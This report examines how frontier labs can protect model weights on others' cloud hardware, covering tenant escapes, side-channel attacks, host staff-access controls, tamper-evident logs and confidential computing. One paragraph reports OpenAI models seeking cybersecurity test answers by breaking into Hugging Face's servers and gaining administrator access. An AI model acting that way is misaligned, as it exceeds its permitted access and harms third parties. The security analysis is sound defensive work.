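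The test clusters may also differ from the ones customers pay for. A provider that wants a good rating has a reason to prepare its cluster carefully, but the company with the badly divided backend network blamed one of its omissions on the rush to hand over the machines.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the result, since worried customers are more likely to pay for ratings. The individual findings are still fairly credible, because the flaws were already public and the providers later fixed them. vCluster's confirmation also supports the findings because, although the company sells the remedy, it had to admit publicly that a customer had used its product unsafely.

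### Earlier failures, from Azure to Hugging Face

The largest clouds have had similar problems. In August 2021, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, got into the accounts and databases of several thousand Azure customers through a feature of Microsoft's Cosmos DB database, without any mistake by the customers. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, Microsoft switched the feature off within 48 hours of the report, but any access keys already copied remained valid. Microsoft told more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers to replace their keys. Wiz thought many more customers were at risk because the flaw had been open for at least several months.

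Wiz later examined companies that host AI models. Model files in some common formats can contain programs, so a host that runs its customers' models may also be running their code. In 2024, Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share and run AI models, and broke out of its own tenant environment. Wiz could then have reached other customers' private models. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a tenant stealing weights. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problem.

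In January 2024 the researchers also reported a flaw at another AI host, Replicate. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the flaw would have exposed every customer's prompts and results. TechTarget reports that the researchers found similar problems in SAP's AI service.

The Nvidia flaw in the SemiAnalysis test was another of Wiz's discoveries. It let a malicious container take full control of the machine it ran on, including every other customer's data and models there. Wiz reported it in May 2025 and Nvidia published a fix on July 15. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* concludes that hosts should always back containers with at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. The SemiAnalysis results support this advice. More than eight months after the fix, the testers could still escape from containers at several providers, but each time they landed inside a virtual machine. They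 did not try to break out of the virtual machines, so they didn't show how strong that second barrier was.

In July 2026, OpenAI models looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and had administrator-level access to several clusters by the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that OpenAI's models accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

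### Leaks between virtual machines

Virtual machines can also leak information to each other, because two on the same server may share a processor and its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. One tenant can sometimes work out what another is doing by measuring how the processor behaves. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes these attacks as especially worrying for public clouds, where strangers share hardware.

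VUSec, a security research group at VU Amsterdam, showed that such attacks can work outside the laboratory, which had been unclear for years. The group combined two processor flaws, known since January 2018, that cloud companies believed they had dealt with, and stole a web server's secret key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud. The attack took 15 hours on average, according to *Rain* (2026). The group attacked only its own virtual machines, with the knowledge of Google and AWS. It found no direct risk to customers' data on AWS.

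An attack like this has to run on the same physical processor as its target, and it extracts data too slowly and unreliably to copy terabytes of weights. But an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes long, so a tenant might still be able to steal the key that protects the weights.

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published a related attack that lets a virtual machine read memory belonging to the host's software. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* says the attack works on all AMD Zen processors and on older Intel ones. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing protections can be used against it, and that Intel engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them.

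A flaw in the virtualization software can be more damaging because the attacker doesn't have to extract data bit by bit. In July 2026 researchers disclosed Januscape, a flaw that had been in Linux for 16 years. A tenant could use it to take over the physical server and every virtual machine on it, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. The tenant needed root access inside its own virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have. The host also had to allow nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). The developers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, advised operators to turn that feature off until a fix was ready. Customers could not turn it off on the host themselves and could only ask whether the operator had.

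### Why large labs rent whole machines

Frontier labs avoid much of this by renting whole clusters of bare-metal servers. No other tenant's virtual machine runs on the same processor, so data can't leak to another tenant through it. The lab installs its own operating system and runs its own Kubernetes. Only labs that run their own service have this option. If AWS runs a model on Bedrock, AWS decides how to isolate it from other workloads.

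Nanos and colleagues add that the labs generally give the operator read-only access to their systems. The operator can see that a GPU has failed, for example, but can't change settings or install software. On one cluster in the test, by contrast, a single key belonging to the provider gave root access to every server, and anyone who stole it would have had the same access.

Read-only access prevents sabotage, but it can still let an operator copy the weights. To prevent theft, a lab would have to limit the operator to temperatures, error reports and similar data, and block access to the disks and memory that hold the model. The article does not specify what the labs let operators read.

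Bare metal also leaves some equipment shared. The servers may be on the same backend network as other customers' machines, which the host must divide correctly. Many servers also contain a network card with its own processor and operating system, which hosts use to run firewalls and keep customers' traffic apart. In Nvidia's default setup, the card accepts commands from whoever administers the server. On bare metal that is the customer, who could therefore tamper with the card meant to isolate them. Nanos and colleagues had checked only a handful of providers for this and found at least one server where the connection to the card was open.

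Wiping the server's disks doesn't remove changes to the card, so a dishonest tenant could leave it compromised for the next one. Nvidia offers a stricter mode that blocks the customer's access to the card, and SemiAnalysis recommends that hosts also reinstall the card's software whenever a machine moves to a new customer. A lab moving onto used machines has to rely on the host to have enabled that mode and reinstalled the software.

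None of this stops the host, which controls the network cards and the computers used for remote repairs, and whose technicians can open the servers. Read-only access restricts the operator's accounts, but a technician can remove a disk without an account. Encryption would protect the disk but not the server's memory, and researchers have broken several of the trusted execution environments meant to protect it.

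A lab can check its isolation from other tenants by running a test like SemiAnalysis's inside the cluster it rents, but this method can't show whether one of the host's technicians has opened a server.

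## Limits and logs on the host's own staff: AWS, Google and Microsoft

Cloud companies limit their own staff's access to customer data in two main ways. They can build servers that give staff no way to read the data, or they can allow access when there is a reason for it, ask the customer first and keep a record. AWS built its current servers the first way, while the best-known controls at Google and Microsoft work the second way. In each case the host designs and runs the control and keeps most of the evidence that it works.

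### AWS: servers that staff cannot log in to

In AWS's server design, the Nitro System, separate cards with their own processors handle storage, networking and management, leaving only a minimal hypervisor on the main processor. A security chip protects the firmware from unauthorized changes. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to these servers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine.

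If a server develops a fault while running a model, an AWS operator can send it only commands from a fixed administrative list. The operator first needs a short-lived digital token for particular machines, and the server checks the operator's permission again before running a command. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect. AWS logs every request, including those it refuses. It doesn't ask the customer to approve the commands, because none of them should expose the customer's data.

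Staff cannot investigate the most subtle faults this way. If the customer asks, AWS works with them to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. A model owner would be wise to use dummy weights for this, since engineers can presumably see much more on a debugging machine.

AWS also makes this promise in its contract. In section 96 of its service terms, AWS (2026) states that its staff have "no technical means or APIs" to read or copy a customer's content on Nitro servers, and lists no exception for emergencies or legal orders. The promise covers attached storage only if it is encrypted.

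AWS also promises not to use customers' content to compete with their products, a limit SpaceX did not mention when describing its lease to Anthropic. But customers waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers, and section 96 gives them no right to see the log. These are the standard terms, and a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI has probably negotiated its own.

### What NCC Group reviewed in 2023

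In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity firm, to review the Nitro design. The Spanish edition of NCC Group's report, Redford and Kuan's *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (2023), examines seven claims and finds that the design fully supports all seven. They include the claims that staff cannot log in, that administrative commands cannot reach customers' content, and that no employee can install code directly on a server.

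NCC reviewed the administrative commands, the staff who may use them, and how AWS develops and installs the software behind them. It did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, their firmware, the wider control plane or physical security. The reviewers interviewed AWS engineers and read documents, some of which they could open only on AWS's own system, but did no hands-on testing. Redford and Kuan state that they cannot vouch that what AWS told them is accurate or that AWS built the system as designed.

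The review is therefore good evidence that AWS did not plan a way for its staff to gain access, but it is not evidence that no such way exists in the finished system. The parts it excluded are also the ones through which a host could most easily reach the weights.

NCC gave some weight to AWS's incentives, arguing that the company has no business reason to let employees see customers' data. That argument works for most customers' data but is less convincing for frontier weights, because Amazon trains its own models and could learn a lot from a competitor's. NCC also concluded that a rogue operator or developer could not slip unauthorized functions into the software. This protects against individuals, but if AWS itself decided to add such a function, the code would go through the same tests and get the same signature as any other update.

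AWS has since begun to fill one of the gaps. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS used formal verification to show that one machine's private data cannot reach another party without authorization. This method uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible sequence of events, rather than testing a sample. A computer has checked the 330,000-line proof. It covers the commands for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) work correctly.

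The engine runs on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor, so a model owner would have to ask whether the accelerator servers it rents also use the engine. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, but there is little outside scrutiny so far. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists four items under "Independent Validation of Our Claims". AWS wrote three of them, and the fourth is NCC's 2023 review.

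### How far the promise reaches on Bedrock

AWS says its operators also cannot reach data that customers send to a GPU or other accelerator. The servers it has named include several types with GPUs and those with its own Trainium and Inferentia chips. None of the seven claims NCC reviewed mentions accelerators.

A model owner that rents these servers is the customer, so section 96 protects its weights. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model in its own account. The promise about "Your Content" may therefore protect the businesses that send prompts rather than the owner of the weights, which depends on a private agreement.

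AWS has extended the Nitro approach to Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference software. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that Mantle has no tools an operator could use to log in, and that it accepts only signed software. The services that handle model weights also use attestation. Anthropic or OpenAI would benefit from this if they could check the signed statements themselves, but AWS does not mention letting model owners do so. Mantle's design does not rule out the staff review of prompts that some Bedrock models require.

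### Google: approvals, logs and keys

Google Cloud offers three controls that a customer can combine. Access Approval requires the customer's consent before Google staff see the customer's data, and Access Transparency records what the staff then do. Key Access Justifications lets the customer refuse requests to use an encryption key.

When a Google employee needs to see a customer's data for a support request, Access Approval requires the customer's permission. Google notifies the customer by email or an automated message, and one of the customer's administrators approves or denies the request. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the employee gets access only after approval, and the customer can withdraw approval at any time. The customer can also view Google's history of requests.

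Access Transparency then logs the employee's actions. According to Google Cloud, each entry includes the data affected, the action, the time, the reason, and the employee's location, employer and type of job. A customer can compare the entries with the request it approved, and may notice if someone hired to fix a network problem has opened a storage bucket.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the gaps, which apply to approvals as well as logs. Google records nothing for the customer if the law forbids telling them about the access. Its general policy is to notify an organization before giving its data to a government, but a secrecy order overrides this. The logs also omit access by staff to whom the customer has granted ordinary permissions, although a separate audit log can record it.

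For a model owner, the most important gap is access by Google's automated systems, which Google does not log for customers if the code has passed a multi-person internal review. That rule is reasonable for backups and maintenance, which would otherwise fill the log with millions of entries. But an automated job could copy weights as well as an employee could, and only Google employees would have reviewed it.

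Google can also approve its own requests to deal with urgent outages. It marks these as automatically approved, so the customer can find out afterwards. This exception doesn't apply to customers that use certain European data-control packages.

The third control covers access to encryption keys. When Google's systems or staff need a key, they must give a reason from a fixed list, and the customer's policy accepts or rejects it. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* says some customers can have an outside company hold the key and enforce the policy. The available features depend on the customer's compliance package.

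Customers have to take the reason largely on trust. Google might cite a production alert, and the customer usually can't tell whether there was one. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* includes a code for requests that have no reason available, which can happen because of a bug or temporary error. A customer could reject all of Google's own requests, but Google Cloud warns that this makes the service less reliable and hampers recovery from outages. A company that serves a model to millions of people would find that hard to accept.

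Google Cloud's *Supported services* shows that the logs cover its virtual machines and its own AI chips (TPUs). Coverage of Vertex AI is less complete, with an exception for customers that serve a model they trained themselves in their own container, which is close to what a frontier lab would want to do. It is unclear whether this exception applies to Claude on Vertex AI. The logs go to the customer whose data Google's staff accessed, and when Google runs the inference, that customer may be the business sending prompts.

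### Microsoft: Customer Lockbox

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox resembles Google's Access Approval. When a Microsoft engineer needs a customer's data, either because the customer has asked for help or because Microsoft has found a problem itself, the engineer requests temporary access limited to the service in question. The customer approves or rejects the request in the Azure portal. Unanswered requests expire. The customer's activity log shows each request and decision.

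The customer has to switch Lockbox on, and it doesn't cover every service. Directions on Microsoft (2026) lists virtual machines, storage and Azure's OpenAI service among the supported services. On the OpenAI service, Lockbox lets a customer such as a bank control access to its own data, but it doesn't give OpenAI a veto over access to the weights, which Microsoft holds under its own license. Anthropic would have more control over access to its weights on Azure if it rented the machines as a customer, because Microsoft would then send the access requests to Anthropic.

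Lockbox also has broader exceptions than Google's system. In an emergency outside normal procedures, such as a major outage or a security incident, staff can get access without sending a request. The same applies to outside legal demands and to engineers who see data by accident.

| | AWS Nitro | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's approval | Not needed, because staff have no route to the data | Required with Access Approval | Required with Customer Lockbox |
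| Main record | All administrative requests | Staff requests and actions | Staff requests and the customer's decisions |
| Who keeps it | AWS's Nitro developers | Google, which shows it to the customer | Microsoft, which shows it to the customer |
| Emergencies | The design has no bypass | Google may approve its own request and records that it did | Staff may get access without a request |
| Secret legal orders | No exception in the service terms | No request or log entry for the customer | Staff may get access without a request |
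| AI chips and services | Accelerator servers; Bedrock's Mantle software | TPUs and virtual machines; Vertex AI with gaps | Virtual machines; Azure's OpenAI service |

AWS's design is the strongest of the three against a dishonest employee, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a request carefully. Google gives customers the most information to review. An employee at Google or Microsoft who wanted to avoid the customer's scrutiny would try to use the emergency exception, so a model owner should ask who can declare an emergency and who reviews that decision afterwards.

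### Digital escorts on US defense systems

Approval does little good if the person who gives it cannot judge the work. ProPublica's July 2025 article *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* describes an example. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. US rules restricted who could handle the data, so Microsoft had American "digital escorts" with security clearances enter the engineers' commands for them.

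An engineer filed a ticket briefly describing the job, such as updating a firewall. An escort picked up the ticket, met the engineer in a video call, received the commands and entered them into the government's system. The escorts often had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some were former soldiers with little coding experience. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but "really can't tell".

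Microsoft replied that its overseas staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It also cited the escorts' training and an internal review process called Lockbox. A former Microsoft executive who had worked on the program said that audit logs could reveal problems. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had abused the arrangement.

Three days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. In August the department ordered an outside audit of the program, including the code the engineers had submitted.

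The arrangement had lasted nearly ten years by then. The department had more leverage over Microsoft than almost any other customer, yet its former chief information officer, John Sherman, told ProPublica that he had not known about the arrangement. A log would have accurately recorded a cleared American entering commands but omitted the most important fact, which was who had written them.

A model owner that approves a Lockbox or Access Approval request is in a similar position to an escort. The owner reads a short reason and gives permission, then an engineer who knows the host's systems much better does the work. The owner could ask to see the exact commands in advance and have its own specialists check them, but that would be slow during an outage and would require specialists who understand the host's internal tools.

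### The 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service

In 2023 hackers linked to China read email in Microsoft's cloud at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and got into the accounts of more than 500 people. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the breach.

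The hackers forged the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made tokens signed with it work for organizations too. Microsoft's systems treated the intruders as legitimate users, and the company did not notice them.

The State Department detected the intrusion on June 15, when a rule its security team had written flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule used a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a more expensive license, so an organization with the basic license could not have run the same check. By then the hackers had been reading email for at least a month and had downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft later made more of these logs available at no extra charge.

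Nobody has established how the hackers obtained the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said that the key had most likely ended up in a crash dump (a copy of a computer's memory made when a program fails) and that the hackers had most likely stolen it from an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it no longer had logs to prove this, because it kept them for only a limited time. The Board later learned that Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft corrected its account in March 2024, after the Board repeatedly asked about it.

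Outsiders carried out this breach, so it does not show how Microsoft would behave if it were hiding something. But Microsoft had every reason to find the answer and still couldn't, so a model owner that suspected a theft a year after it happened might get no answer even from an honest host. The breach also shows that customers can catch what the host misses if the host gives them detailed logs and they know what normal activity looks like.

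### What a log can prove

An entry in a host's log that shows misconduct is strong evidence, because companies rarely invent records against themselves. The absence of such an entry is much weaker evidence that no misconduct occurred, since the host may have deleted the entry, never written it, or recorded the access under an innocent reason.

Google signs Access Approval requests so that the customer can detect later changes, but by default it uses a key that Google manages. Anyone who controlled that key could produce a valid signature, much as the hackers produced valid login tokens in 2023. Customers can use their own signing key instead, and keeping that key outside Google's cloud would make an approval much harder for Google to forge.

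A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect deleted or rewritten entries. Each new entry gets a hash, a short string of characters computed from the entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The host could recompute them all, so it has to regularly send the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as the model owner or an auditor. If the host later rewrites the log, its hashes will no longer match those copies.

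The hashes can also form a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it. An auditor can then confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a billion using about 30 hashes, without reading the other entries. This helps a cloud company, which can't show one customer the records of others. Customers would still need to compare the hashes they receive, because the host could otherwise keep two versions of the log and show them to different customers.

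None of this reveals an access that the host never logged. An outside auditor can look for such omissions by arranging a known access and checking that it appears in the log. AWS already tests its monitoring with simulated attacks, according to Redford and Kuan, but its own staff run them. An outside test would find a broken log, but it would probably not catch a host that recorded everything except one theft.

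Website security certificates use a better approach. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, browsers such as Chrome require evidence that the issuer has submitted a certificate to public logs. The logs are useful because those browsers will reject a certificate that an issuer creates in secret.

A model owner can get a similar effect by controlling the key to its encrypted weights. If the host has to send a request to the owner's key management system each time it loads the model, the owner logs each request itself and can keep the log for as long as it likes. Google's option to have an outside party hold the key comes close to this. An unexpected request would be an early warning that someone was trying to load the weights on another machine.

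However, the owner's log records nothing after the owner releases the key. It would contain the same single entry whether the server then ran normally for a year or a technician copied the server's memory the next day.

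## Confidential computing: the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights after a server has received the key, when the owner's log can no longer help. It uses the server's hardware to keep the host out of the memory that holds the decrypted weights. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design for running a model this way on a host's machines. The host would still own the building, servers and network, but all it would have of the model is an encrypted file and a running program it cannot look inside.

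Pattern Labs is now called Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's study of weight security, which strongly recommends confidential computing for the models that most need protection. The two documents are therefore not independent endorsements of the approach.

### How the enclave gets the key

The design involves three parties that don't trust one another: the model owner, the host, and the customer who sends prompts. Protecting the weights and protecting the prompts are separate goals, and a service can achieve either one without the other. The weights are protected in six steps:

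1. The model owner encrypts the weights on its own systems and uploads them to the host's ordinary storage. It typically encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one, which never leaves the key management system (KMS).
2. The host starts an enclave, meaning a trusted execution environment (TEE) with a program inside it. The program is a loader, which fetches the weights, runs the model and returns its answers. It can communicate only through one channel, which the host's software relays.
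3. The hardware computes hashes of the loader, the operating system and the startup software. Changing any of that code would change its hash.
4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the hashes and the public key, and the enclave sends it to the KMS.
5. The KMS verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software the owner approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
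6. The enclave recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The host relays every message between the enclave and the KMS, so it can copy the reply in step 5. It can't decrypt the copy without the temporary private key, which stays inside the enclave. The host also can't substitute its own public key, because the hardware's signature would no longer match the document.

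If the host starts a modified loader that writes the decrypted weights to a disk, the loader's hash will differ from the approved one and the KMS will not release the key. The owner must keep its list of approved hashes current. If it retires a loader because of a security flaw but leaves the hash on the list, an attacker could start the old version, pass the check and exploit the flaw. The KMS must also withhold the key from any enclave in debug mode, which lets an outsider watch the program run.

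The loader contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could take it apart and find them. It also doesn't depend on a particular model, so one well-designed loader can run many models and may rarely need changes. This helps because the parties have to inspect every new version.

### Where the KMS sits

The enclave protects the weights only if the KMS applies the owner's rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it.

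| Location of the KMS | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's key service, in the owner's account | Often has built-in support for checking enclaves | The host could bypass the rules, and anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account could rewrite them |
| The owner's own machine, possibly at another cloud | The host has no control over the rules | The owner must build a secure KMS, check attestation documents correctly and protect an outside connection |
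| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected memory | The owner must still build the KMS, and the enclave may have no permanent storage for the key |

Using the host's own key management service (KMS) defeats the enclave's protection because the host already has the encrypted weights on its disks. If the host also controls the key, it can decrypt a second copy on another machine without breaking into the enclave, which keeps running normally. Pattern Labs and Anthropic object to a KMS controlled by anyone other than the model owner for the same reason.

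Putting the KMS inside the enclave is the strictest option, and RAND's two highest security levels effectively require it. But some enclaves lose everything in memory when they stop, so the owner might have to keep one running permanently to preserve the key.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights, so that a thief couldn't get the key from it at any other time. This would suit a small, restricted release better than a public service with thousands of servers, some of which are probably restarting at any given moment.

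### Who inspects the code

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. The loader has to decrypt the weights, so a badly or dishonestly written one could leak them. The model owner needs to read the source code to rule this out, and the host needs to read it to make sure the loader doesn't expose customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the model owner and host share ownership of the code or publish it, which would let customers inspect it too.

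Servers run a compiled program, however, and whoever compiles the source code could add something to it. A reproducible build solves this problem by turning the same source code into an identical program every time. The host can build and publish the loader, and the owner can build its own copy and compare the two. If they match, neither company has to trust the other's build. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into a container and turning the container into an enclave image. If that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source code, or rely on a program that an independent organization has built and vouched for.

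The loader also includes third-party software, such as the PyTorch machine learning library, and a flaw in any of it could let an attacker into the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting with an empty image and adding only what the loader needs.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its guidance for companies that deploy proprietary models, is less strict about source code. It says the parties don't normally need unrestricted access to each other's code. They can instead agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key. Nvidia reserves source review, outside audits and reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance.

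Companies that regard their inference software as a trade secret are more likely to accept Nvidia's approach. But a signature shows who produced a program, and here that may be the party the owner of the weights is worried about. The disagreement matters most when the host runs inference, as AWS does on Bedrock, because the host then supplies much of the software that handles the weights. An owner that runs its own service on rented machines can write the loader itself.

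The inspection also has to cover who can log in. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a Kubernetes administrator can normally enter a confidential virtual machine and read the data inside. The hardware allows this because it is designed to keep out the hypervisor, not users whom the virtual machine accepts. They release keys only to an attested application, rather than to the whole virtual machine, and disable the tools that copy its memory.

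### Bringing the accelerators inside

Accelerators do most of the computation, so a TEE on the server's main processor is not enough. In the simplest case, the accelerator has its own protected memory, encryption and attestation, so the KMS can release the key directly to it and the main processor only passes along encrypted data. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. Nvidia's system needs a TEE on the main processor, so a serious flaw in Intel's or AMD's protections could expose weights on an Nvidia GPU.

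If the accelerator has no such features, the owner can attach it to the main processor's TEE. The hardware can block every other program on the server from using the accelerator, or the owner can treat the whole virtual machine, accelerator included, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE also lets an attacker look for flaws in an entire operating system.

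Pattern Labs and Anthropic use Nvidia's H100 as their example and don't discuss Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS promises that its operators cannot reach data on Trainium servers, and Google includes TPUs in the staff-access logs it shows customers. Those commitments cover only employees' access, so a model owner would have to ask each company whether its chip can decrypt weights in its own memory and sign a statement about its firmware.

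Attestation is also weaker when the host designs the chip. Nvidia, Intel and AMD can vouch for hardware in someone else's data center, but if a Trainium chip or a TPU signed an attestation document, Amazon or Google would be vouching for itself. AWS's Nitro Enclaves, one of the systems in the white paper, have the same weakness.

### How Nvidia's protection works, and what is undocumented

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It has published overviews but left much of the detail undocumented. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University therefore worked out the design from patents, open-source drivers and tests on an H100, and published the results in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025).

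When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware. The GPU and the protected virtual machine then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. A firewall closes the routes the host would normally use to read the GPU's memory or change its settings. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million addresses in the GPU's control space. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned another value. Nvidia has not documented what most of these settings do, so the researchers could not tell whether leaving them visible was a risk.

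For attestation, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. Verification software compares these with reference values from Nvidia and uses another Nvidia service to check whether the certificates are still valid. A model owner that relies on this system can trust the host less, but has to trust Nvidia to make the chip, sign the firmware, and supply the correct reference values and certificate status.

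Gu and colleagues then examined six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On several, the system encrypted the contents but exposed other information. A hostile host could follow some of the GPU's activity, estimate the size of some transfers from their timing, and possibly interfere with the order of commands. The researchers reported these problems to Nvidia. They did not report recovering any weights.

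They could not inspect the most important route, though, because weights reach the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source computing software. They saw CUDA request encryption keys but could not follow the data from there, so they could only infer that it encrypts the weights. A later test by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai provides some support for this inference. While 8.25 gibibytes of data moved from a newer Nvidia GPU to the main processor, they recorded decryption operations covering 8.44 gibibytes. Weights mostly travel the other way, but it would be odd for Nvidia to encrypt data in only one direction.

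It is unclear which of the chip's security processors handles attestation. Nvidia named one in a talk and another in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider this harmless, since both processors are inside the protected boundary. But the discrepancy shows how little an outsider can check, even with the hardware and the time to reverse-engineer the drivers.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the best recent measurements. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, using one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Confidential computing reduced model-serving throughput by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, and typically by 30 to 40% with standard software.

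| Workload | Setup | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU | Patched software | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% in the worst case |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs | Tuned | 1.5% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs | Tuned | About 3% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, short answers | Tuned | 14% less output |
| Training two models of about 40 billion parameters, eight GPUs | 16-bit or tuned | Each step took 11–13% longer |

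Most of the avoidable loss occurs because the main processor sends the GPU many small instructions, and encrypting the control channel adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions per text-generation step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51 and reduced output by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by having the processor send instructions in bundles. Another common cause of loss is software that must wait for each result from the GPU before continuing. Asad and Grunseid patched their software to transfer results in the background, which removed nearly all the loss on a single GPU.

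Encrypting traffic between GPUs slowed those links by 10 to 18%, and tuning cannot remove this slowdown. A model owner can limit the effect by reducing the traffic. MiniMax-M2.7 ran almost as fast on four GPUs as on eight, and lost half as much speed to encryption. Long answers also help, because much of the encrypted traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt. Training involves more communication between GPUs, and one training run with lower-precision numbers slowed by 24%.

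Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. If it used all that capacity for inference, a 3% loss would be worth about $93 million a month and a 35% loss nearly $1.1 billion. A lab might accept the smaller loss for better security, but the larger one would probably rule out confidential computing while chips are scarce.

Asad and Grunseid's employer presumably has a commercial interest in a low figure, but their method is sound and they report the bad results along with the good ones. Nvidia gives a similar figure, with protected inference running at up to 98% of normal speed.

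The larger doubt is whether the result applies to frontier models. The biggest model tested had 397 billion parameters and fit on one server, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic say today's largest models have up to a few trillion. A model spread over several servers needs fast connections between them. Nvidia's confidential mode on this hardware prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually would, so the data must take a slower, encrypted route. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this slowdown or the time needed for attestation and startup.

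Their patches were not yet standard in model-serving software. An owner that wanted the low figure would have to maintain its own version and inspect it again after each change. Its engineers would also lose some tools for finding slowdowns, because confidential mode disables detailed GPU measurements to prevent leaks.

Older figures were much worse. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35 to 63% on an H200, a Hopper-generation GPU, running a small Llama model with software from early 2025. Those results help explain why confidential computing has a reputation for being slow, but they are weak evidence of how tuned Blackwell systems perform.

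### What companies have deployed

Nvidia calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for companies that supply models. Its reference architecture for proprietary models, last updated in June 2026, follows much the same sequence as the white paper. In it, a developer delivers encrypted weights to a customer's own data center, where a key service releases the key only after attestation. The developer controls the key, and the customer's prompts stay private.

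The architecture is a blueprint, so its publication doesn't show that any frontier lab has adopted it. The example that Nvidia validated uses the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller product than the B200s in the benchmark. The security company Fortanix supplies the attestation and key management in that example, but Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* says other suppliers could do the same job.

In October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version closer to the way large labs rent computers. It lets frontier developers run protected models on dedicated servers at outside cloud companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* explains that the lab operates and verifies the environment itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. If it works as described, it would address the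 main weakness of ordinary bare metal, where the host still controls the hardware.

Nvidia also says that Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, use the technology on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights in customers' own data centers, and that the speech-recognition company Deepgram does something similar with Fortanix. SpaceX is therefore protecting its own weights on machines that other companies control. Anthropic's weights are also on another company's machines at Colossus, but SpaceX's public description of that lease doesn't mention whether Anthropic has the same protection.

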